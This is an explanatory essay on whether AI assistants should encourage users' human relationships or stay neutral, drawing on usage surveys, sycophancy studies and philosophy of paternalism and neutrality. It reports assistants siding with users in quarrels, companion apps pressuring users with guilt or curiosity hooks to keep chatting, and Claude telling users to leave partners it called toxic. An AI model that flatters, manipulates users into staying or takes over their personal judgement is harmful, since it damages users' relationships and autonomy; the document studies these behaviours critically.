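# Should AI assistants encourage human relationships or stay neutral about how users live?

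## The choice an assistant faces when a user talks about being alone

Most people use AI assistants, which are chatbots built on large language models, for information or help with work. Some also talk to them about their feelings, and a smaller number treat them as friends or partners. When a user describes a life with few people in it, the assistant can help only with the request, or it can offer encouragement, which here means suggesting, without being asked, that the user seek contact with other people. Those who want assistants to stay neutral say each person should decide how much company to keep. Those who favour encouragement answer that saying nothing also has drawbacks, because relationships matter so much to a good life and chatbots are so easy to talk to.

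Suppose Ruth moved to a new city for a job three months ago. Every evening she talks to an assistant about her day, her new manager and the novel she is reading. One evening she writes that talking to it is easier than seeing people, and she asks for help planning another weekend alone. She does not say that she is lonely, and she has never told the assistant whether she wants it to comment on her social life. She might find it easier because her job exhausts her, because she dreads being turned down, or because she has always liked her own company.

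### Five replies

The assistant could suggest a walk by the river, a museum and a recipe for one for the weekend, without mentioning other people. It would be assuming that Ruth knows what she wants and would bring up her social life if she wished to discuss it.

The assistant could also ask Ruth whether she wants a quiet weekend or would like to spend some of it with other people. This relies on Ruth being able to work out what she wants and being willing to say so. Asking seems cautious, but it isn't entirely neutral, since few people would ask someone planning a party whether she would rather stay in.

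The assistant could plan the weekend and mention other people once, say by adding that the local library runs a book group on Saturdays. This is mild encouragement. The assistant would be assuming there is a fair chance that Ruth would welcome company or has overlooked an easy way to find some, and that she can ignore the remark without harm if she doesn't want company.

The assistant could also keep raising the subject, on Friday, on Sunday evening and again the following week. A developer who chose this approach would be assuming that Ruth's lack of interest is part of the problem, and that someone else can judge better than she can how she should spend her time. The developer would also be betting that repetition works and does not drive her away.

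Finally, the assistant could invite more talk with itself, suggesting that she come back on Saturday night and describe the museum. This treats AI company as good enough for her, or at least treats more of it as harmless. The risk is displacement, in which time or confidences that would otherwise have gone to people go to an AI. If the assistant also tells Ruth that she is right to find people tiresome, with only her word as evidence, it is being sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or praises the user without justification.

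A single reply can combine several of these. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which sets out some of the company's rules for such replies, includes a sample user who says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model answers that it is there to add to the good things people give, and that the user deserves connection with others too. It also invites more conversation by offering to be there "anytime", and closes by asking what makes talking to it feel easier. The sample user had made no practical request, however. Ruth has asked for a plan, and a reply that discussed her feelings but left out the weekend would not give her what she asked for.

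### What kind of influence each reply is

Ruth has given no instruction about her social life, so whatever the assistant does about it is its default behavior. Any of the five replies could be the default. One of them is saying nothing about other people, so a developer who has the assistant stay silent on the subject has still chosen a default.

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters people's choices without removing any option or making it much more expensive or difficult to choose. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term in 2008. If the assistant offers Ruth four plans and lists the book group first because people tend to pick the first option, that is a nudge, and she can still choose the museum. Saying "you might enjoy meeting some people" is closer to ordinary advice, since Ruth can see its purpose and argue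 with it. This difference matters because a common complaint about nudges is that they work best when nobody notices them.

Paternalism is influencing or overriding a person's choice for that person's own good, on the view that someone else judges it better. Philosophers who follow Joel Feinberg call it soft when the choice is badly informed or not fully the person's own. Ruth may believe, wrongly, that everyone in the city already has all the friends they want, or she may be in the middle of a depression that makes every outing look pointless. Hard paternalism sets aside a choice that she has made freely and with the facts in view. (Writers on nudging sometimes use "soft" differently, for any influence that leaves a person free to refuse. On that usage, even a nudge against a well-considered choice is soft.)

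Paternalism can also concern means or ends. If Ruth wants friends and thinks practising conversation with a chatbot will help her make some, an assistant that questions this method is dealing with her means. If she wants solitude and the assistant tries to make her want friends, it is dealing with her ends. Repeatedly reminding her about the book group after she has thought it over and decided she prefers to be alone would be hard paternalism about ends, which few people defend. Mentioning the group once, when she said last month that she hoped to meet other readers, would be very different. The assistant may not know which of these Ruth wants, so it may not know which kind of suggestion it is making.

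Neutrality means not acting on the judgement that one permissible way of living is better than another. A neutral assistant would plan the solitary weekend as carefully as a weekend full of visitors. It could still suggest meeting people because Ruth has said she wants to, since that relies only on her own judgement. Perfectionism is the view that some ways of living are better than others and may be promoted for that reason. On this view, friendship could be worth recommending to Ruth even if she feels no lack of it.

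Both sides can appeal to reflective endorsement, the approval a person would give to a habit or influence after thinking it over with the relevant facts. In Ruth's case, this means asking whether she would be glad or annoyed that the assistant had mentioned the book group, a year on and knowing what those evenings had done to the rest of her life. But the assistant has to reply on Thursday, before she has that hindsight.

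### Loneliness, isolation and solitude

Ruth writes about spending time alone, which reveals little about how she is. Loneliness is the distress of having less or poorer company than one wants. Social isolation is having little contact with other people, whether or not one minds. Chosen solitude is time alone that a person wants. Ruth may be isolated and content, while her new manager, who has a full calendar but nobody to confide in, may be lonelier. An assistant will misjudge many people if it always treats a quiet weekend as a sign of a problem or always treats it as a preference.

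Researchers can measure isolation by counting, for instance, how many people someone saw last week, but to measure loneliness they have to ask how the person feels. The most common instrument is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, published in 1978 and one of them, Daniel Russell, revised in 1996. The revised version has 20 questions, including "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" and "How often do you feel left out?" Some are positively worded, such as "How often do you feel that there are people you can talk to?" None of the questions contains the word "lonely", which people are reluctant to apply to themselves. Respondents answer never, rarely, sometimes or always. These answers score one to four points, in reverse order for the positively worded questions, so totals range from 20 to 80.

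A one-point change on this version is small. Ruth would lower one of her 20 answers by a single step, saying she "rarely" feels left out instead of "sometimes", and her other answers would stay the same. Scores in adult samples typically have a standard deviation of seven to ten points, so one point is roughly a tenth of the usual spread between people. Ruth might not notice it. An average change of one point across a large group can still matter, because a few people may have changed a lot while most did not change.

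A one-point drop means something different on other versions of the scale. A popular short form asks only about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated, with three possible answers to each, so totals run from three to nine and one point is a sixth of the range. Some studies report the average answer on the one-to-four scale instead of the sum. A one-point drop in that average would be equivalent to Ruth moving a full step on every question, an enormous change. A reported effect on loneliness is therefore hard to judge without knowing the scale's range.

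The scale's question about lacking companionship also does not specify that the companion must be human. If Ruth counts her evenings with the assistant as companionship, her score can fall without her having met anyone, and she would then be less lonely but as isolated as before.

### Companion apps, general assistants and how many people use them

A companion app is a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or character, such as Replika or Character.AI. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is sold for many tasks. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) distinguishes companions, which are designed for sustained social and emotional interaction, from systems that mainly answer questions or help with discrete tasks. The distinction affects what Ruth could reasonably expect. Someone who downloads a companion app has asked for company, and invitations to talk more are part of what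 the app offers, but someone who opened a general assistant to plan meals hasn't asked for that.

People's use of chatbots doesn't closely match the marketing, though. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) found that companionship grew out of features that both kinds of chatbot share, such as constant availability and personalised replies. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that emotional support often begins in the middle of an ordinary task. Ruth's evening conversations, for example, might have started with a question about bus routes.

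The best recent US survey of how many people use chatbots for support or company is *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), for which the Pew Research Center questioned 5,119 adults in February 2026. One in ten said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, as did one in five of those under 30. Four percent said they use them for companionship. These are shares of all US adults, about half of whom never use a chatbot. Among those who do, about one in five use them for support and one in twelve for companionship.

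Larger figures usually come from broader questions. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) screened 4,031 adult internet users in the United States in May 2026 and classed 27% as companion users because they had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, which published the results, reports that 66% of this group had used AI to entertain themselves and only 20% had turned to it when lonely. That 20% amounts to about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's figure for companionship. But 38% of the group agreed that they sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone, which would raise the estimate to about 10%. Asked whom they would generally rather talk to, 59% chose friends and family, 11% chose AI and 27% valued both about equally.

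The figures vary even more among young people. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) describes a survey in the United States and Britain in which nearly 80% of 18- to 34-year-olds said they had some experience of using chatbots for companionship. Fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI, and no other age group had a higher rate. For American teenagers, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites one survey in which 13% used AI for emotional support and another in which 52% regularly used it for companionship, a gap so large that the surveys were probably measuring different habits.

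*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 adults in Britain, taken before a four-week trial. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The sample matched the census, but the figures may be high because participants were willing to spend a month talking to a chatbot. Of those who had used AI this way, 68% had used a general assistant and 5% a companion app. Similarly, 83% of companion users in the Elon survey used ChatGPT and 8% used Character.AI. Companion apps are still large businesses. Replika's developer reported more than 40 million users in 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that some services claim tens of millions of active users. These totals do not show how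 many people return every evening, as Ruth does.

The shares are much smaller when measured by conversations or messages in developers' logs. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examined about 4.5 million conversations with Claude and classed 2.9% as affective, meaning that an emotional or psychological need motivated them. Most of those were requests for advice or coaching, and companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. The United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which studied users' chat logs, found that people treated ChatGPT as a companion less often than as an assistant or adviser, but did so gradually more over time.

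This is consistent with the surveys, which count people rather than conversations. A man who has 40 conversations with an assistant about spreadsheets and one about his divorce counts as someone who uses AI for emotional support, though only one of his 41 conversations is affective. The practice therefore looks marginal when measured by conversations, while a count of everyone who has ever tried it makes occasional use look habitual.

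The narrowest figure is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025), so that is at least 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI was looking for signs of emotional reliance, meaning dependence on an AI for support that crowds out other support or interferes with daily life. (*From Reliance to Overreliance* uses the phrase for any use of an AI for emotional support, and calls the excessive kind overreliance.) OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method can change the numbers considerably, and that its detection has to tolerate some false alarms. Ruth would probably not be counted, because although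 she has said that talking to the assistant is easier than seeing people, nothing in her message shows that she has given anyone up for it.

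## How assistants already influence users' social lives

An AI assistant will affect a user's relationships if she talks to it about them, because its training makes some replies much more likely than others. This is true even if the company that makes it has never considered whether it should bring up other people. For example, a user named Ruth might write that she cancelled a trip to see her old friend Dana on the morning she was due to travel, and that Dana has stopped answering her messages. If Ruth asks whether Dana is overreacting, the reply could affect whether she calls Dana that evening, even if it doesn't encourage her to.

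### How training favours agreement

A language model first learns to predict text. It can then produce many answers to Ruth, from "yes, she is" to "you probably owe her an apology", and the developer has to make some of them more likely than others. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes two replies to the same message, and a human rater picks the better one. The developer collects many thousands of these choices and uses them to train a second model, the preference model, to predict what raters will pick. The assistant then answers new messages, the preference model scores the answers, and training adjusts the assistant to give high-scoring kinds of answers more often.

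In the usual version, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores, *a* and *b*:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}$$

If two replies have equal scores, raters are equally likely to pick either, and a gap of one point means they pick the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time. If raters choose the reply that takes Ruth's side 55 times in 100, the gap is only 0.2. But training rewards the assistant for higher scores, not for matching the 55–45 split, and the reply that takes Ruth's side scores higher every time. Developers usually limit the drift by adding a penalty for moving far from the original model, but a slight preference among raters can still become a strong tendency in the assistant.

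The rater also judges the reply without knowing what happens next. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, who propose an optional mode trained for wellbeing, argue in *Position* (2026) that this is why preference training serves people badly when they ask about their personal lives. A rater's choice takes little effort and is available immediately. Whether Ruth and Dana made up becomes clear weeks later, if anyone asks, and by then many other things could explain it. Developers rarely measure such outcomes and would struggle to trace them to a particular reply, so the training relies on immediate approval.

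This argument is about incentives, and a more direct test only partly supports it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 360 artificial conversations, chosen because they were likely to lead an assistant to take over the user's judgement. They sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had a preference model choose among them. Choosing from more replies hardly changed how often the chosen reply took over the user's judgement. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, therefore neither encouraged nor discouraged such replies. Developers now also train assistants on examples generated from written principles, so raters' preferences are only one of several influences.

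### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Assistants seem to side with the user more often than people would. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on three sets of messages. The first contained 3,027 requests for advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in every case the forum had said yes. The third contained 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They took the poster's side in 51% of the forum cases and endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful acts.

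The 49% is best read as the gap, in percentage points, between how often the models and people endorsed users' actions. Stanford University's (2026) announcement of the results applies the figure to both the advice requests and the forum posts. The forum posts were selected so that the human rate was zero, and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. On the advice requests, people endorsed 39% of actions, and the models endorsed about 48 percentage points more.

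Parts of the study's method probably exaggerate the contrast. In the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the models had to answer the forum posts with only a verdict. A model that guessed at random would have sided with the poster half the time, so the 51% figure may reflect poor judgement as much as flattery. On the advice requests, the researchers counted only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action, which left 885 of the 3,027 for the median model. They ran the tests between March and August 2025 on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, all of which now have successors. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has been declining from one generation of models to the next, though it hasn't disappeared.

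Cheng and colleagues asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. They had instructed one version of the model to treat the participant's conduct as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, whether they should apologize, try to make things better or change something about themselves. Those who had talked to the approving version scored about half a point (10%) lower than the others and thought themselves 25% more in the right.

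The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a single reply. Approving replies lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had read an approving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest. Telling people that a human had written the reply made no difference to its effect on repair. Approving replies may have had these effects because they were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. In Ruth's case, the assistant might discuss how exhausted she was without mentioning that Dana had taken the day off work.

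These experiments compare approval with disapproval, so the critical version may have caused some of the gap by making people more contrite. The researchers also measured intentions within minutes of the chat and did not check whether anyone apologized. More apologizing isn't always better, either. The real conflicts were ambiguous, and an assistant that talked Ruth into apologizing to a friend who regularly mistreated her would score well on this measure.

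Still, the result is directly relevant to training because participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they were also 13% more inclined to use the same assistant again for similar questions. If Ruth were the rater, she would probably pick the reply that made her less likely to ring Dana.

### Making it harder to say goodbye

Developers can also profit from longer conversations. Anderson and colleagues point out that charging by use, or setting targets for how many users return, rewards continued interaction even when less of it would be better for the user. Under a flat monthly fee, a talkative user costs more to serve but may also be less likely to cancel. The incentive is clearest for companion apps, since their product is conversation and many of them sell advertising or paid extras.

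*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers held 200 short conversations on each of six popular apps, with GPT-4o writing the user's side, and ended each one with a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of them then checked the 1,200 replies for emotional pressure to stay, and found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. The researchers report the average for these five apps, which is 37%. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced none, and including it lowers the average to 31%. The pressure appeared after only four exchanges, so it does not depend on a long relationship with the user.

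The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

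| Reply to a goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Implies the companion will suffer | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Presses the user to answer a question | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
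| Describes physically stopping the user | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.)

The hint worked best, with people who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sending 3.6 further messages on average, compared with 0.23 after a plain farewell. They stayed because they were curious, and enjoyment did not explain the effect of any of the tactics. Appeals to guilt also kept people writing, partly because they angered participants, who wrote back to object. Feeling guilty apparently did not explain the effect. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

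Users' complaints may not discourage the most effective tactic. Clinging and threatening replies made people want to quit the app, but the hint did not. De Freitas's later summary, in the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), adds that curiosity has less pull on people who suspect manipulation, but a friendly "one more thing" gives them little reason to suspect it.

The experiments show that a reply can delay someone who has decided to go, but not that talking to the assistant replaces time with friends. The delay was only 80 seconds, and the researchers did not follow participants beyond the session. A delay matters more if it happens every evening or if the user was leaving to meet someone. The audit also excluded general assistants, so it provides no evidence that Ruth's assistant would behave this way.

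### Rulings on partners, friends and dating

The best evidence on general assistants comes from conversation logs. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or with actions that go against their values. They call this disempowerment. In Ruth's case, Claude might tell her that Dana is a narcissist, tell her that Dana doesn't deserve an apology, or write a cutting message that Ruth sends unchanged.

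Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out conversations where the issue was unlikely to arise, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of the three risks in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels. The software also grouped and summarised similar conversations, so the researchers could see patterns without reading anyone's chats.

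Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 showed the potential for seriously distorted beliefs, one in 2,100 for distorted value judgements, and one in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild cases were far more common, at between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations for each risk. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle reached at least the moderate level on one of the three risks (the figure in Anthropic's own summary is about 9.5%), compared with under 1% of those on software development.

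One group of conversations, which the software named "Personal Lifestyle and Behavioral Arbitration", concerned how users should live. In conversations of ten to more than 200 exchanges, Claude judged users' choices about dating, spending, gaming, drug use and careers. It told them what they "should" and "must" do and set strict routines, without asking what they thought made a life worthwhile. Users kept asking whether their choices were okay and replied "you're right" or "I'll do it". The classifier rated this group moderate. In a group that it rated severe, Claude called people's partners toxic or manipulative and told users to leave or block them, and users decided to end relationships on that basis. A language model wrote the published summaries, which give no count for either group, so they are better evidence that such conversations happen than of how often they do.

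Most of these conversations contain only the potential for harm. The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,500. In around 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached to romantic interests, relatives or former partners. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, because the method could detect regret only when users returned to the same conversation to express it.

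Users had usually asked for these rulings. Anthropic describes people voluntarily giving up their judgement, with "Claude obliging rather than redirecting". Users also tended to like the result. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell below average where users seemed to have acted on the advice and regretted it. That drop is partly built in, because the classifier used regret as one sign of these cases, but it still illustrates the problem with training on immediate approval, since Ruth would give her thumbs-up before Dana had read the message.

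### When the assistant says nothing about other people

All of these assistants expressed a view or applied pressure, but an assistant that does neither can still influence users' relationships. Cheng and colleagues considered including neutral replies in their experiments but found that people often took them as approval. Ruth could likewise take a cheerful plan for her solitary weekend as approval if she is half wondering whether she spends too much time alone. Developers therefore can't prevent this influence by leaving relationships out of an assistant's instructions. None of these studies tested whether mentioning other people would influence users' relationships for the better.

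## The argument for staying neutral

An assistant that never mentions other people can still affect how many of them Ruth sees. Those who want assistants to be neutral can accept that. They object to a developer deciding that Ruth would be better off with more company and building that opinion into software that hundreds of millions of people use. In steps, their argument is:

1. Reasonable people disagree about what makes a life good.
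2. How much company to keep is part of that disagreement.
3. Anyone with great power over other people should not use it to promote one side of such a disagreement.
4. An assistant with very many users gives its developer that kind of power.
5. The developer therefore should not have the assistant favour sociable lives over solitary ones.

Political philosophers developed most of this argument with governments in mind. Its claims about disagreement apply fairly easily to assistants, but its claims about power need more defence.

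### Whether people disagree about company

In *Political Liberalism* (expanded edition, 2005), the American philosopher John Rawls treated conflict between religious, philosophical and moral doctrines as a permanent condition of democracy. He thought that people who reason carefully and in good faith still reach different conclusions, because the evidence is complicated and their experiences lead them to weigh it differently. Some of them may still be right. A developer could be sure that friendship matters more than solitary achievement and still accept that it should not act on this view when dealing with people who reasonably reject it.

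People disagree less obviously about company than about religion. Almost everyone thinks friendship is good, and *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) cites research in several countries that found social connection to be important across cultures. But people disagree about how much company a person needs, what kind, and what is worth giving up for it. Someone might reasonably spend a year of weekends learning the cello instead of seeing friends, and a father of four might want nothing more than a weekend alone.

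Perfectionists, who believe that some lives are better than others, can still accept a limited form of neutrality. Friendship and understanding may both be valuable even if no common scale ranks them. The philosopher Steven Wall has proposed that a government that promotes good lives should stay neutral between ideals that reason can't rank, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007). Under a similar rule, an assistant would not keep suggesting that a scholar with two close friends find ten. The rule might not protect someone with no relationships from such suggestions, because a perfectionist may think that reason can rank that life below others.

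John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives a different reason for leaving the amount to Ruth. Mill argued that adults should learn from other people's experience but have to work out for themselves which parts apply to their own circumstances and character. He added that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, while society has to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit the case. A default is one such presumption. Even if research showed that most people who spend every evening alone would like more company, Ruth would be the best judge of whether she is one of them.

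Mill did, however, allow people to press even unwelcome advice on each other about how to live, as long as the person concerned made the final decision. His principle would count against an assistant that refused to help Ruth until she had rung a friend, but not against one that mentioned the book group.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar claim about self-knowledge in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*. When Patel asked how to keep people's relationships with AI healthy, Zuckerberg said that "people are smart. They know what's valuable in their lives." He added that if a designer thinks a habit is bad and the user finds it valuable, the user is usually right. He also accepted that products sometimes go wrong and that designers should try to prevent this.

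Patel answered that TikTok users might not say they are happy with how much time they spend on it. This is a good objection, because what people do each evening can differ from what they would endorse on reflection. Mill's point is also narrower than Zuckerberg's. Ruth knows best how her evenings feel, but she has no special knowledge of how a year of them will affect her friendships. Zuckerberg also had a commercial interest in the question. In the same answer, he said that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about 15, and suggested that AI could help people who have less connection than they want.

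### Why power calls for neutrality

Charles Larmore and Ronald Dworkin gave two of the best-known reasons why governments should stay out of disagreements about the good life. Larmore's reason is respect for people as beings who can think and act for reasons. A government that makes people obey its principles therefore owes them a justification they could accept. A justification that assumes a contested view of the good life fails for everyone who reasonably rejects that view.

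Dworkin's reason is that people are responsible for their own lives. He accepted that everyone is influenced by other people's examples and exhortations, but he wanted this influence to come from the separate decisions of millions of free people, not from political majorities imposing theirs on everyone. An assistant's default doesn't arise that way. Ruth's sister, a colleague and a magazine columnist may all tell her to get out more, but each of them could have said something else. When an assistant gives millions of users the same advice, a few employees may have decided on it in one meeting.

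Perfectionists reply to Larmore that respecting Ruth is different from respecting her current opinions, which she can revise if someone gives her a good reason. An assistant that told her why she might enjoy the book group would be treating her as a rational person. Defenders of neutrality answer that some convictions are so central to who people are that official disapproval of them marks those people as lesser citizens. This answer works well for a nun's commitment to silence. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it doesn't protect commitments that are peripheral to a person's identity, and Ruth's plans for one weekend are probably peripheral.

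### Neutral in effect, aim or justification

People who call for neutrality can mean several things by it. Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), defines them for governments, but his definitions can be adapted to assistants. An assistant's default breaks neutrality of effect if it makes one way of life more successful than others, by winning it more followers or making it easier to live, and nothing offsets this. It breaks neutrality of aim if the developer chose it to make one way of life more or less successful. It breaks neutrality of justification if the developer's basic reason for choosing it is a judgement about how good a way of life is.

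An assistant cannot achieve neutrality of effect, because every default influences people. Planning Ruth's solitary weekend well makes it easier for her to spend it alone, while mentioning the book group makes her slightly less likely to do so. Patten points out that even basic legal freedoms are not neutral in effect, because dull and unpopular ways of life lose followers once people are free to leave them. There is also no obvious baseline for measuring an assistant's effect. A developer could compare Ruth's social life under its default with her life under a rival's assistant, or with her life before she used one, and get a different answer each time.

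Training an assistant to have no effect would make matters worse. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray imagines a developer that measures how conversations shift people's voting intentions and adjusts the model until the shift is close to zero. The resulting model would try to stop people from changing their minds, perhaps by hiding important information or lying. Likewise, if Ruth were about to join the book group of her own accord, an assistant trained to leave her social life unchanged would have to talk her out of it.

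Neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification are still possible, because they restrict a developer's reasons rather than the results. A referee can be neutral between two teams even though one of them will lose. Neutrality of justification is easier to check. Outsiders can't see the mixed motives of people inside a company, but a company that publishes its rules can also publish its reasons for them. Anyone can then judge whether those reasons depend on the view that sociable lives are better.

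However, this is a weak safeguard against commercial pressure. Suppose a developer has its assistant invite Ruth back on Saturday night because longer conversations bring in money. Nobody at the company has judged that an evening with the assistant is better than one with friends, so the justification is neutral, but the assistant is still steering Ruth. Patten sees the same problem with a government that establishes an official church only to strengthen its own authority. He proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires a policy to accommodate rival ways of life equally. For example, a council that lets any group book a playing field treats softball and cricket equally, even if the area has too few cricketers for a game.

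| Default | Neutral in effect? | Neutral in aim? | Neutral in justification? | Neutral in treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying nothing about other people, to avoid taking sides | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it serves all requests equally well |
| Encouraging contact, because friendship makes lives better | No | No | No | No |
| Inviting more conversation with the assistant, because it earns money | No | Debatable, since extra conversation is only a means to income | Yes | No |

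An assistant could treat its users equally by commenting on how they spend their time only when asked. It could also make suggestions in both directions, so that Ruth hears about the book group and someone with a full diary hears about a quiet walk. Patten allows governments either approach, and he also lets them provide things that almost every way of life needs, such as a fire service. Some people would include friends among those things. He treats neutrality as a strong reason that others can outweigh. If he is right, a developer may favour company, but only with a good justification.

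Stray suggests a test for political answers that could also work here. He would ask people on each side of a dispute whether an answer fairly includes their view, then choose the answer with the highest equal approval from both sides. A developer could show people who love solitude and people who love company several possible replies to Ruth's message. A plan that listed the book group among six things to do might win 70% approval from both groups, while one that began with a paragraph on the importance of friends might win 90% from those who love company and 30% from those who love solitude. Someone would still have to decide whom to survey.

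Neutrality also rests on values of its own. Jeremy Waldron notes in *Neutrality, Political* (1998) that critics see in it a bias towards individuality as a way of life, and Michael Sandel's review *Political Liberalism* (1994) asks whether anyone can justify people's rights without assuming some view of the good. The worry is especially strong when the subject is time with other people. If Ruth grew up believing that she owes her grandmother a visit every Sunday, an assistant that presents the visit as one leisure option among several has already taken a side. Patten accepts that neutrality rests on a principle that is not neutral, that people should have a fair opportunity to live by their own convictions. On that basis, the assistant should treat the visit as a duty if Ruth does.

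One objection applies to every version of the argument that concerns a developer's reasons. George Sher argued that governments shape people's preferences whatever they do, so doing it on purpose takes away no more autonomy. If the same is true of developers, the case against deliberate encouragement must rest on something other than Ruth's freedom to choose. Some philosophers argue instead that such encouragement is insulting.

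### Why help can be insulting

Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong argue that paternalism is insulting even when it helps. Carl Fox quotes both definitions of paternalism in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?* (2019). For Shiffrin, paternalists substitute their own judgement or action for someone else's, in a matter that is properly that person's to control, because they regard their own as better in some respect. For Quong, paternalists try to improve someone's welfare or interests because they doubt that person's ability to manage the matter well, even with the relevant information. He thinks this treats an adult as having a lower moral status.

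Quong's condition about information matters in Ruth's case because she has lived in the city for three months and may not know that the library has a book group. An assistant that tells her about the group gives her a fact, implies nothing about her competence and leaves the decision to her. If it mentions the group again on Friday and on Sunday, she learns nothing new, and the repetition implies that the developer doubts her ability to act sensibly on what she knows. An older definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2005) requires interference against a person's will. On that definition, even the reminders might not count as paternalism unless Ruth had told the assistant to stop.

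Users can't see a developer's motives, so they must guess what a suggestion means. Fox discusses Nicolas Cornell's example of a park ranger who puts up a sign forbidding climbing on some rocks. The ranger wants to protect rare lichens, but climbers may think the authorities doubt their judgement about safety. Cornell counts the sign as paternalistic because this reading is reasonable. Fox thinks that uses the word too broadly, but users could misread a harmless remark from an assistant in the same way. Ruth might take "the library runs a book group" to mean that she seems to have no friends.

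Fox also denies that the insult of paternalism is special. A burglar treats his victim as someone whose rights don't matter, which is insulting in the same way. Paternalists differ because they act out of concern for the person, which softens the insult and partly excuses them if they are wrong. This excuse applies better to Ruth's sister than to an AI company. Fox describes a utilitarian who interferes in people's lives to maximise total happiness without caring about any of them as individuals. A developer that adjusts a default to raise its users' average wellbeing score is in much the same position, even if its employees are kind.

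Quong thinks paternalism is easier to justify between friends than from a government, because a friend knows the details of someone's situation. Jonathan Turner, in *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024), argues nearly the opposite, because a law that makes everyone wear a seat belt involves no judgement of any particular driver and doesn't lower anyone's standing among their neighbours. Turner also denies that doubting a person's judgement implies that she matters less, since equal moral status doesn't depend on equal ability.

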